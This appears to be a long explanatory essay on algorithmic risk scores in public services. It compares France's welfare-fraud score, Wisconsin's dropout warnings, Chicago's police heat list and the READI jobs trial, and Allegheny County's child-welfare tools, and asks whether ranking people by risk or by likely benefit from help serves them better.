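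The pre-filled forms may help claimants more than the new score does. CNAF (2026) reports that people accepted 96 percent of them without asking for a change. Acceptance does not prove that a form is right, but payroll data should prevent many overpayments and underpayments without anyone having to undergo a check. The reform will also reduce inspectors' other work, and the fund expects to use some of the time saved for more checks based on the score. These would reach people further down the list, so single parents should make up a smaller share of those checked, even though more of them would be checked.

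### Looking for people who do not claim

The fund says in a footnote to its account of the new model that it also uses its data to target campaigns telling people about benefits they may be entitled to, especially the in-work benefit. The footnote gives no results. Members of the ethics committee called this work an essential counterweight to the search for overpayments, and the fund agreed to devote part of its December 2025 meeting to it.

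For outreach, the score's target has to change from risk to whether someone qualifies for a benefit and is not receiving it. The fund can estimate this for a low-paid worker who already gets housing benefit, because it knows that person's income and household. It knows much less about people who claim nothing, who may be missing out on the most. A letter helps only if the person then applies and gets the money. A good test would be to send letters to a random half of the people the fund identifies and compare how much each half receives a year later.

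The risk score itself could also be used to help households. The fund says it will use the model to plan ways of preventing overpayments, and committee members suggested comparing a prevention campaign with targeted checks. An adviser could call households with high scores before their next declaration is due and go through the form with them.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the fund's refusal to abandon the score. They argue that the score discriminates against single parents, women, poor people and other legally protected groups. French law allows a practice that disadvantages a protected group only if the practice is a necessary and appropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

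The Défenseure des droits, who heads an independent public body that protects people's rights, submitted her observations in October 2025. She accepted that saving public money and fighting fraud are legitimate aims. But she concluded that the fund had not given enough information to show that it needed to check some groups more heavily, and had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. She also rejected the fund's claim that a check has no significant effect on a claimant, because it intrudes on private life and can make people feel under suspicion.

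The fund answers that a score for overpayments will inevitably select more people with low incomes, because they receive the benefits most prone to error. It adds that random checks would put more pressure on other groups, such as households with no income. It also told the court that its study of who gets high scores was not reliable or significant enough to prove discrimination. The claimants in the case find this surprising, since the fund's statisticians had used data on all benefit claimants in 2024. They add that most groups' shares of the top scores under the old model matched their shares of the people inspectors checked.

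Whether the score is necessary depends partly on how much better it is than chance. Suppose that 55 of every 100 checks it prompts find a long overpayment, and that 49 of the 100 households checked are single parents. Random checks would find one 18 percent of the time, so the fund would need about 306 random checks to find 55. Those would include about 49 single parents, the same number as before, but 257 other households instead of 51. At that success rate, using the score reduces checks on other households without increasing checks on single parents. If the fund made only 100 random checks, it would check about 16 single parents but find only 18 long overpayments. At a lower success rate, the case for the score would be weaker. The claimants say the fund's own statistics show that the score is ineffective compared with other kinds of check, which the fund disputes.

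The claimants also object to particular variables, which the fund defends as information it needs to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that asking for a child's age to calculate a payment harms nobody, but using it to decide whom to inspect puts some families at a disadvantage.

The fund and the claimants also disagree about who makes the decision. European data-protection law restricts significant decisions that a computer makes on its own, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The fund says its inspectors decide, and notes that 37 percent of households with scores of 0.9 or more had no check within a year. The claimants point out that the chance of a check rose steadily with the score, from 28 percent for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 percent for those above 0.9.

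The new model has not ended the case. The fund published the new model's code in January 2026 but still refused to release the 2018 version's. The claimants responded that the new model discriminates in the same ways, and asked the court to end the scoring from 1 January 2026 if it rejects their main arguments. By then, ten more organisations had joined them. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) urged the court to refer the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. The written phase was due to close at the end of January, and the group expected a hearing in the spring. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a ruling.

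## Do the people at highest risk gain most from help?

If the French fund had advisers call households before their next declaration, the advisers would probably start with the highest scores. Most organisations that use a score to offer help rank people by risk and work down the list until the places run out. That makes the best use of the places only if the people at highest risk would also benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their study of care management. Working out which patients would benefit most is a difficult causal question, so health systems assume that it is those with the greatest needs, and then have only to predict need.

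It is plausible that people at the highest risk gain most from help, because someone at low risk has little to gain. If a tenant has a 10 percent chance of falling into arrears, debt advice cannot lower that chance by more than ten percentage points. But a tenant who has no income and already owes a year's rent may not gain much from an hour of advice either.

### Two places for four households

Suppose a charity can afford to help two of four households that are at risk of eviction.

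| Household | Risk without help | Risk with help | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| C | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| D | 10% | 9% | 1 |

If the charity chooses by risk, it helps A and B and prevents 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 evictions on average. If it chooses by effect, it helps B and C and prevents 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Choosing by a more accurate risk score would not prevent more evictions, because the risks in the table are already exact.

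Choosing by risk is still better here than drawing lots, which would prevent about 0.36 evictions. But that depends on how much help lowers B's risk. If help lowered it only to 55 percent, choosing by risk would prevent 0.10 evictions and drawing lots would prevent 0.18.

The reason is that

reduction in risk = risk without help × share of that risk that help removes

and a risk score estimates only the first factor. Help removes two-thirds of B's risk but only about a twentieth of A's.

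To choose by effect, the charity has to estimate the treatment effect for each kind of household. Let Y(1) be the outcome with help and Y(0) the outcome without it, with 1 standing for an eviction and 0 for no eviction. For households with features X, the average treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

For B this is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The charity can never observe this effect directly, because it sees what happens to B either with help or without it, but not both. It could check a risk score by waiting to see which unhelped households lose their homes, but it has no such check for the effect on a single household.

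An experiment solves the problem for groups. If the charity draws lots among similar households, the ones that get help will on average be like the ones that do not, so the effect is the difference between their eviction rates:

E[Y | T = 1, X] − E[Y | T = 0, X]

where T is 1 for households that got help. Without an experiment, the same subtraction gives the right answer only under strong assumptions, as Liu and colleagues explain. They are like the ones needed to undo decision dependency, but they must hold for outcomes with help as well as for outcomes without it.

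Effects are also harder to measure than risks. With 400 helped and 400 unhelped households and eviction rates near 50 percent, the charity could estimate each rate to within about five percentage points, but the difference only to within about seven. To estimate the effect that precisely for each kind of household it wanted to compare, it would need 800 households of each kind.

### Reminding students about financial aid

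American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 ran trials in which randomly chosen community-college students got texts and emails reminding them to apply before a June deadline. The reminders raised the share who applied in time from 37 to 43 percent in the first year, and from 38 to 50 percent in the second.

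In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the first trial, with 25,167 students, to work out which students the university should have reminded if it could have reminded only half. They built each rule for choosing students on some of the students and tested it on others. The table shows the benefit each rule would have achieved, as a share of the benefit of reminding everyone.

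| Half of the students to remind | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated with a flexible machine-learning method | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated with a simple formula | About 75% |

Reminding the students at highest risk of missing the deadline would have been worse than choosing students at random. Even reminding those most likely to apply anyway would have done well. Athey and colleagues suggest that a reminder is too weak to move students who are far from applying, some of whom had already dropped out, and works better on those who need only a little encouragement.

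The simple formula assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number:

odds with a reminder = k × odds without a reminder

If k is 1.3, a reminder raises a 5 percent chance of applying to 6.4 percent, a 50 percent chance to 56.5 percent, and a 95 percent chance to 96.1 percent. The students in the middle gain most, so the rule ranks them first for reminders. The flexible method could fit any pattern in the students' characteristics, but the differences in effect were small and noisy. It did no better than the rule even with data from a randomised trial of 25,000 students, which is better data than most charities or councils will ever have.

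The university should have reminded everyone, since texts cost very little and there was no sign that they discouraged anyone. The trial's more important lesson is that the students least likely to apply probably needed something stronger than a text, such as a person to fill in the form with them. A university that texted them because they were at highest risk might wrongly think it had dealt with the problem.

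### When the poorest gain less

A more expensive form of help shows a similar conflict. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. This was three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending there. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied 4,749 eligible households, some in villages that received the money and some in villages that did not. They used 16 characteristics, such as household size and major possessions, to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much it would gain from it. They then compared the half predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most, though some households were in both groups.

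The money raised household consumption by 64 percent more in the half that gained most than in the poorest half. Without the money, people in the poorest half consumed 45 percent less than people in the half that gained most. The households with large gains tended to be bigger and have more working-age adults, who may have been able to invest the money in a business. The poorest households were more often headed by someone young or old.

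Whether the charity should prefer the larger gain depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person. Economists represent this with a curve, W, that rises more slowly as people get richer. The value of helping someone is

W(y + Δ) − W(y)

where y is what the person would consume without help and Δ is the increase. If W is a straight line, only the size of the gain matters. The more it bends, the more a small gain for a very poor person can outweigh a large gain for someone better off.

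Haushofer and colleagues describe the bend using a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Someone who values every dollar equally would accept $50 instead of the toss, and someone with a more sharply bent curve would accept less. Judged by consumption, helping the half that gained most was better unless the curve was so bent that a person would accept $36 instead of the toss. Even at $33, the best use of the money gave between 41 and 64 percent of the places to households outside the poorest half, depending on whether the researchers measured consumption, assets or income. In the version published in the American Economic Review, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless one's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

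Whatever keeps people poor may also keep them from benefiting from help. In Kenya, widows' households and those with few working-age adults seem to have gained less from the money. Elsewhere, discrimination might prevent members of a minority from using a grant to start a business. A charity that chose recipients by how much they would gain would then pass over these people because of their disadvantage. The researchers acknowledge that this could deepen inequality, and suggest giving such households longer or different help instead of excluding them.

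Choosing recipients by effect also requires deciding which effect to measure. On an index of how often families skipped meals or otherwise went short of food, the poorest half gained as much as the half that gained most. The researchers put less weight on this result because every household got the same sum and a large family had to share it among more people. Still, a charity that cares mainly about hunger has less reason to pass over the poorest than one that cares about income. The conflict also may not arise everywhere. Haushofer and colleagues mention a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no evidence of it.

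### Wisconsin's accurate warnings

Wisconsin started with a prediction, whereas the researchers in New York and Kenya started with a specific form of help and asked who should get it. Since 2012, the state's Dropout Early Warning System has estimated how likely pupils in grades 5 to 8 are to finish high school on time and labelled each one low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors use the labels mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The state recommends starting with the high-risk group, but each school decides what to offer, such as tutoring or counselling.

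In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders and found that the scores predicted well which pupils would graduate on time. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group did, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and less than 70 percent of the high-risk group.

The researchers used regression discontinuity to test whether the labels helped. They compared pupils just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk, which was a predicted graduation chance of about 75.5 percent. Pupils at 75.4 and 75.6 percent are almost alike, but only the one at 75.4 percent gets the high-risk label. If the label leads to useful help, pupils just below the line should graduate more often than those just above it.

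Labeling pupils high risk instead of moderate risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6. For moderate instead of low risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The label may therefore have had no effect or a large benefit. A gain of five points is about the difference between a school with a slightly below-average graduation rate and one of the better schools in the state. The comparison also covers only pupils near the cutoffs between labels, so it doesn't measure the effect on those at the very highest risk.

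One likely explanation for the weak result is that schools lacked the staff or guidance to do much with a warning. Trials elsewhere have also been disappointing. The researchers describe one in 73 schools in three Midwestern states, where warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. But at Georgia State University, advisers follow up each alert, and Liu and colleagues report that data-guided advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. This is much better evidence than the university's before-and-after figures, though the trial tested the advice and the data together, so it cannot show how much the score contributed.

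Wisconsin's scores also had a fault that could have directed help away from disadvantaged pupils. They underestimated almost everyone's chance of graduating, but did so more for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80 percent, White pupils had scores of around 35 percent and others around 60 percent. A school that worked through the list from the lowest score would have reached these White pupils before others with the same chance of graduating.

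Perdomo and colleagues propose giving help to whole schools instead. Five schools account for a tenth of all dropouts in Wisconsin. Once the researchers knew a pupil's school and district, grades and other personal details improved the prediction only slightly. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions based on schools or districts would be just as reliable and a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state that knows a school is failing can pay for more teachers, which a counsellor with a list of at-risk pupils cannot do.

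The proposal itself relies on the assumption that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. That is weaker than assuming that the pupils at highest risk gain most, but the Wisconsin data cannot confirm it. The researchers also warn against applying their conclusion to places such as New York City, where pupils and schools may be distributed very differently.

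### Should data rank people at all?

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argues that people debating whether criminal risk scores are biased or accurate tend to overlook the scores' purpose. A score can help a judge decide whom to detain, but it offers little guidance on how to reduce anyone's risk of offending. The paper recommends that courts and prisons use data to diagnose the causes of crime and test remedies instead of ranking people.

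American risk tools have moved partly in this direction. In the 1970s, when many officials had lost faith in rehabilitation, the tools relied on unchangeable facts such as criminal history. From the 1980s, designers added problems that staff could try to treat, such as unemployment and drug use. But they still chose these factors by regression, which finds what predicts rearrest, whether or not changing it would prevent rearrest.

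Barabas and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests and also makes residents resent the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest, and a tool may list it as a problem to treat. Therapy might make someone less resentful, but it would not reduce the policing, so the arrests would continue.

A tool can also leave out a real cause of crime. If nearly everyone in the data grew up poor, poverty cannot predict which of them the police will arrest again. The regression will give it little weight, even if poverty contributed to every crime. A tool built this way tends to make crime look like a result of individual attitudes and habits, because those differ among the people in its records.

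Barabas and colleagues would still let machine learning suggest possible causes, but they would test the suggestions with experiments. They report that only 16 percent of the interventions in a large survey of American criminal justice evaluations had been tested in randomised experiments. Some of the reluctance to run experiments is ethical, since they withhold help from some people who might need it. But when there are too few places for everyone, some people will go without help no matter how the organisation allocates the places.

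A risk score cannot identify causes, but knowing the causes would not settle who should get a limited number of places. Prediction and experiment can also be combined. The best rule for reminding students started with a prediction of who would apply without a reminder, then used the trial to learn how the reminder's effect varied with that prediction. The trial could also show which students responded to reminders before anyone had established why.

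### When risk is a good enough guide

Ranking by risk works well if help removes about the same share of everyone's risk. If help halved the risk of all four households, A's risk would fall by 45 percentage points, B's by 30, C's by 25 and D's by 5, so the charity should help A and B. Ranking by risk also works if help almost always succeeds, because the reduction is then nearly as large as the risk. Liu and colleagues compare this to taking an umbrella, where one needs to predict only whether it will rain. They suggest that a Los Angeles County programme that offers sizeable cash payments to people at risk of homelessness may be such a case, if the money is very effective.

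Evidence from other programmes is mixed. One American unemployment scheme required people to attend employment services if a score predicted a long time on benefits. Better data made the predictions more accurate, but predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Risk was a somewhat better guide in Cook County, Illinois. Using court records rather than an experiment, Liu and colleagues estimate that supervised release reduced missed court dates slightly more among defendants at higher risk. But the estimated effect also differed by race, so ranking by risk would still have missed some of the people whom supervision helped most.

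Choosing whom to help by a poor estimate of the effect can be worse than choosing by a good estimate of the risk. When Haushofer and colleagues used ordinary regression to choose which Kenyan households to help, it predicted gains more than twice as large as the real ones. Staff may also distrust such estimates. In a pilot that Liu and colleagues mention, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended the job programme with the largest estimated effect for each unemployed person.

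An organisation may also choose by risk because it wants to put the worst off first, even if that prevents fewer bad outcomes in total. Among the four households, the help is five times as likely to save C's home as A's, so helping A instead of C makes sense only if the charity considers A's eviction at least five times as bad. Some people would accept that. Liu and colleagues ask only that organisations defend such a priority on moral grounds and not assume that it is also the most efficient use of the money. A charity that cares most about A might do better to offer something else, such as help finding a new home, since A will probably lose the present one either way.

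A charity with no evidence about the effects of its help can first rank households by risk, then draw lots for the last few places among those with similar scores. After a year or two, it can compare the households that won the draw with those that lost. In Chicago, researchers drew lots to decide which men at high risk of gun violence to offer a job.

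## Did scoring people for gun violence work better with jobs than with policing?

The lottery assigned places in the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, which offered jobs and therapy to men who were likely to shoot someone or be shot. An algorithm found half of the candidates by searching police records. The Chicago Police Department had already been using similar records to score people for several years, and its officers had mostly responded by watching those people more closely.

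The two programmes used different models, ran in different years and chose different people, and researchers evaluated them by different methods. Comparing them therefore can't isolate the effect of using a score for jobs rather than policing. But both programmes tried to prevent shootings in the same city by finding the few people most likely to be involved.

### A list of likely victims

The first version of the police department's Strategic Subjects List predicted who would be murdered. According to *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) for the research institute RAND, the model's only two inputs were a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. If police arrested Adam together with Ben, and somebody later killed Ben, Adam had a first-degree link. If police had instead arrested Adam with Carl, and Carl with Ben, Adam's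 link was second-degree. The model added up a person's links over five years, giving more weight to recent ones, and each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before.

This formula did not require a person to have hurt anyone, but it depended on whom the police had arrested, so it reflected the biases in those arrests.

The department planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of its 22 districts, plus anyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times that of the general public. Headquarters then adjusted the selection using its own intelligence. The list took effect on 26 March 2013 with 426 names.

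The idea was to prevent shootings, but the department let district commanders decide how. In one district, the commander and someone from a nonprofit visited listed people or their families, warned them of the danger and offered to put them in touch with services. Elsewhere, listed people mostly got more police attention. Seven districts sent officers to contact them, usually at home, ten told officers to make contact if they saw someone on the list, and five did some of both.

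The evaluators also observed 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered to their superiors, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer. Saunders and colleagues doubted whether any of this counted as a prevention strategy.

### More arrests, but no fewer victims

The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so the evaluators had to construct a comparison group. This was possible because some people with high scores had been left off, either because they lived in a district with many others like them or because headquarters had passed over them. From 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, the evaluators gave each a weight of

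p / (1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance that someone with the same score, age, arrest record and so on would be on the list. A person with an 80 percent chance counts as four people, and a person with a 20 percent chance counts as a quarter of one. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people, although it was only as informative as a sample of 273.

Over the following year, people on the list were about as likely to be shot or killed as people in the comparison group, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. They were also about 50 percent more likely to have a contact card, which officers fill in after stopping or talking to someone.

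The arrest figure is uncertain because it is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The evaluators also tested five outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. Headquarters had used intelligence that was not in the data. If it picked people it knew to be dangerous, they might have been arrested more often even without the list.

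The extra contact with officers did not explain the extra arrests. The police's explanation was that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, they were treating a prediction that someone would become a victim as a reason to suspect him.

The evaluators also found about four fewer murders a month across the city after the list began. But they found at least as large a fall when they tested start dates in any of the previous six months, so murders must already have been declining. The list could hardly have changed the total anyway, because only three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the following year were on it.

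In 2016, O'Neil discussed the evaluation on her blog, mathbabe, in a post titled *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime*. The title fairly summarizes what the evaluators found, though there were too few arrests to show how well the list predicted them.

Weak evidence suggests that the home visits did not help either. In an undergraduate thesis, *Patrolling the Future*, Jiao (2020) compared people on either side of the boundary of the district that tried the visits. Those eligible for the list inside the district were about twice as likely to be found not guilty of all charges, and there was no sign that crime had fallen. Jiao concludes that police were arresting more innocent people. An acquittal can also mean that the evidence was too weak to convict, but neither explanation suggests that the visits mainly provided support.

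### Better predictions and more uses

The department kept improving the model, and by the fifth version it predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months, using inputs such as age, arrests for violence or weapons, and previous gunshot injuries. Its developers, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, reported that 29 percent of the 400 people with the highest scores in an improved version had been involved in gun violence within 18 months. Of the original 426, 29 people, or 7 percent, had been shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. The periods differ, but this looks like a large improvement.

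Scoring people did not give the Chicago Police Department a clearer plan for using the scores. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the department had scored 399,412 people by July 2018, including everyone it had arrested in a four-year period. The scores could cover a driver arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim who had no arrests.

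The police used the scores to choose people for home visits that offered social services, and to help select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. People who received a visit could also face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The county sheriff used the scores in a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to manage anger and resolve conflicts. This was the closest Chicago came to using one score for both support and punishment, but nobody seems to have compared the results.

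Many officers misunderstood what a score meant. One commander thought about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. The department's data listed 16 percent as members. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and some arrest reports quoted them.

The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and the scores counted arrests even when a court had acquitted the person. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five, so there is no evidence that the better predictions protected anyone. The department stopped using the models on 1 November 2019, after spending $3.8 million in federal grants on them.

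### What READI offered

READI began in 2017, after a sharp rise in murders. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty nonprofit, ran it with local organisations in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. Participants could hold a subsidised job for up to 18 months, usually starting with cleaning parks or packing food. On three mornings a week, they were also paid to attend cognitive behavioural therapy, which taught them to notice the thoughts that can turn an argument into a shooting and to practise other responses. The programme drove them to work because travelling across the neighbourhood could be dangerous.

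*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 2,456 men from three sources. An algorithm identified some by using police records to predict who would be a victim of a violent gun crime, or arrested for one, within 18 months. Outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods well recommended others they thought were at the highest risk. The third group were leaving prison or jail. A lottery offered about half of each group a place in the programme.

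The men were at very high risk of being shot or killed. Over 20 months, there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group, who were not offered a place. That was 52 times the rate for Chicago as a whole and 2.7 times the rate for other young men in the same neighbourhoods.

| | Algorithm | Outreach workers | Prison or jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the trial | 1,232 | 878 | 346 |
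| Predicted to be involved in a violent gun crime within 18 months | 13.7% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Actually involved (control group) | 17.4% | 14.8% | 13.5% |
| Shot or killed, per 100 men in 20 months (control group) | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| Started the programme, if offered a place | 37% | 78% | 60% |

The algorithm and outreach workers both found men at high risk, but the workers' candidates had much lower scores. The workers evidently knew about dangers that did not appear in police records.

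They were also much better at getting men to take part. Many of the men chosen by the algorithm were hard to find, and some distrusted the outreach workers. Even so, 55 percent of all the men offered a place attended at least once, about the same as in a programme for teenage boys still at school. Participants earned an average of about $9,650.

### Did the jobs and therapy prevent shootings?

Before seeing any results, the researchers chose a main measure of success. It was an average of three outcomes: being shot or killed, being arrested for a shooting or homicide, and being arrested for another serious violent crime. Being offered a place reduced this index by 0.027 standard deviations. Since only 55 percent of the men took up the offer, the effect on those who did was larger:

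effect on participants ≈ effect of the offer / share who started = −0.027 / 0.55 ≈ −0.049

This is still a very small reduction, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 percent among participants, or 2.2 per 100 men. That result would be statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested three outcomes. If the programme had no effect, three independent tests would have a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of producing at least one result significant at the 5 percent level. Adjusting for this raised the p-value from 0.05 to 0.13. Participants were also shot or killed slightly less often, and arrested for other violent crimes slightly more often, but neither difference was clear.

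READI still saved an estimated $182,000 to $916,000 per participant when the researchers weighted each crime by its cost to society. The program cost about $52,000 per participant, not counting wages. But the savings estimates depend heavily on the fall in arrests for shootings and homicides, and the whole control group had only about 33 such arrests. The higher estimate also assumes that each arrest represents several crimes, since police solve only a minority of shootings.

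### The men whom outreach workers recommended

The results varied with how the men had entered the trial. The table shows the estimated change for every 100 participants.

| | Algorithm | Outreach workers | Prison or jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times shot or killed | +6.4 | −5.6 | −3.6 |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | −1.3 | −3.3 | −0.5 |

Among men recommended by outreach workers, victimisations fell by 43 percent and arrests for shootings and homicides by 79 percent. The main index also improved, and the change was statistically significant even after adjusting for testing three groups. The estimates for the other groups are too imprecise to show whether READI helped or harmed them. For the algorithm's candidates, the 95 percent confidence interval for victimisations runs from about 4 fewer to 17 more per 100 participants.

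The benefit seems to have come from a minority of the men whom outreach workers referred. The algorithm gave about a quarter of these men risk scores above the trial's median, and their involvement in serious violence fell sharply. Involvement barely changed among the outreach workers' other referrals, and there was no similar fall among high-scoring men referred by the algorithm.

Bhatt and colleagues cannot clearly explain this. Outreach workers tried to avoid men who were not "ready" for the programme, such as those intent on revenge, so they may have picked men who were more open to change. But that does not explain why the low-scoring men they picked did not benefit. Those men were just as likely to take up the offer and worked no fewer hours. They may have had less violence to prevent, or outreach workers may have found other help for the low-scoring men in the control group, which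 would hide a benefit from the programme.

What a city should do next depends on which explanation is correct. If outreach workers can recognise men who are ready to change, the city should rely on their recommendations and use the score to choose among the men they recommend. If men did well because they already trusted the workers, the city should instead spend more time building trust with the men the algorithm finds.

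There is good reason to be cautious about these results. The researchers had planned to compare the three sources, which makes the outreach result more credible than one found by searching many subgroups. But they described the comparison as exploratory from the start, and the breakdown by both source and score came later. Only about 220 outreach candidates had high scores, so roughly 110 received an offer and 110 did not. At the rate for all high-scoring men in the control group, there would be about 16 shootings or killings among 110 men in 20 months, so a few more or fewer could change the result considerably.

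The estimates for the three groups must also average out to the overall result. For the effect of an offer on the main index, this gives

(1,232 × 0.036 − 878 × 0.101 − 346 × 0.060) / 2,456 ≈ −0.027

Chance probably exaggerated the difference between the groups. Taken at face value, the estimates would mean not only that READI produced an improvement of 0.101 among the outreach workers' candidates, but also that it made the algorithm's candidates slightly more violent. The outreach result is a good reason to run another trial, but it is weak evidence that a new programme would cut shootings by 43 percent.

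### Is there any longer follow-up?

The researchers planned to follow the men for 40 months, according to the UChicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023). The website of Sara Heller, one of the researchers, lists a paper on the programme's long-term effects on crime and health, but there seem to be no published results as of early December 2026. It is therefore unclear whether any benefit lasted after the jobs ended.

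The most recent publication, *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025), draws on 2022 interviews with 99 current and former participants. Many described being numb to violence after losing friends and relatives. The researchers suspect that therapy was essential, because earlier job programmes had not reduced violence on their own.

The interviews can suggest why READI might work, but they can't show whether it did. Outreach workers helped to find former participants, so men who had stayed in touch were probably more likely to be interviewed. Of the 106 interviews, seven were with men who had not joined READI, and 78 were with men from North Lawndale, the only site where the trial's estimate pointed towards more violence.

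### What made the difference?

What the models predicted explains little of the contrast between the two programmes. The later police models and READI's algorithm had almost the same target, involvement in gun violence within 18 months as either a victim or an offender. This target was awkward for the police, because an officer needs to know whether to protect someone or investigate him. It suited READI better, because a job and therapy might help a man avoid both shooting and being shot.

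As with the landlord's tenants, the consequences of a false positive depended on the action. Of the 426 people on the first police list, 397 were neither shot nor arrested for a shooting in the next year, but they could still expect more attention from officers. In READI's control group, 84 percent of the men were not involved in a violent gun crime within 18 months, and similar men who won the lottery were offered a job.

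The two organisations also defined success differently. An arrest for a shooting counted against READI, because it suggested that a participant had shot someone. For the police, the same arrest could mean a solved crime, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the list may have improved justice in this way. A department that judged the list by arrests could have called it a success even though the people on it were no safer.

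READI's outreach workers sometimes spent months gaining a man's trust before he joined. Police officers would have found it harder to gain that trust, particularly if accepting their help meant harsher charges after the next arrest. To use its list for a program like READI, the police department would have had to pay for the jobs and let someone else offer them.

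## Did a child-welfare score do better when it offered help?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has two scores that predict almost the same event, a court removing a child from home. County staff have used one since 2016 to help decide which families to investigate, and the other since 2020 to decide which parents of newborns to offer extra support through a programme called Hello Baby.

The two scores predict very similar outcomes, so they differ mainly in what happens to people with high scores. But they cover different families, and the county kept the investigative score when it added the supportive one. Parents who accept help from Hello Baby can still face an investigation if someone reports them.

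### Deciding whom to investigate

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. Other reports mostly concern neglect and make up about 85 percent of the total. For these, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) shows them a score from 1 to 20.

The model estimates, for each child in the household, the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026). It uses birth records, earlier child-protection reports, and the family's dealings with the courts, the jail and other county services, but not race. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

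The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), later versions dropped this target because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A neighbour with a grudge can report a family repeatedly. Removal is a better target because it requires a judge's order, but it still depends partly on which families people report and the county investigates. It is also subject to decision dependency, since an investigation may lead to help that prevents a removal.

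If a household scores 18 or more and includes a child under 16, the software shows a high-risk warning instead of a number and selects "investigate" by default. A supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Staff can override either default, and in the tool's early days supervisors overrode about a quarter of the high-risk defaults. The investigator never sees the score, so it cannot directly influence whether a child stays at home.

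### The dispute over race, poverty and disability

In a 2022 review published with the Pulitzer Center, the Associated Press questioned whether tools like the AFST were reliable and warned that they could entrench racial disparities. About 13 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of its child-welfare reports involve a Black child. In 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the AFST discriminated against families with disabilities.

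The county answers criticism about race by arguing that screeners' decisions were more unequal without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Before 2016, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Part of that gap reflected differences in risk, but 6 points remained between reports that would have had the same score. After the county introduced the AFST, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk reports. The racial gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or 48 percent.

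The researchers could use abuse reports as a comparison group for removals, because the county investigates all abuse reports regardless of score. They had no comparison group for investigations, so another change that affected Black and White families differently could explain some of the investigation result. They found no sign that the gap had already been closing. Two of the three researchers receive funding for their work with the county.

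The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports a larger figure, a 73 percent fall in the removal gap. That figure comes from an earlier draft of the same research and covers only the families the county investigated, so the published figure is safer to quote.

The study also reports fewer false positives and false negatives for both Black and White children, but it defines these errors by whether a child was later removed from home, so it cannot show whether the removals were justified.

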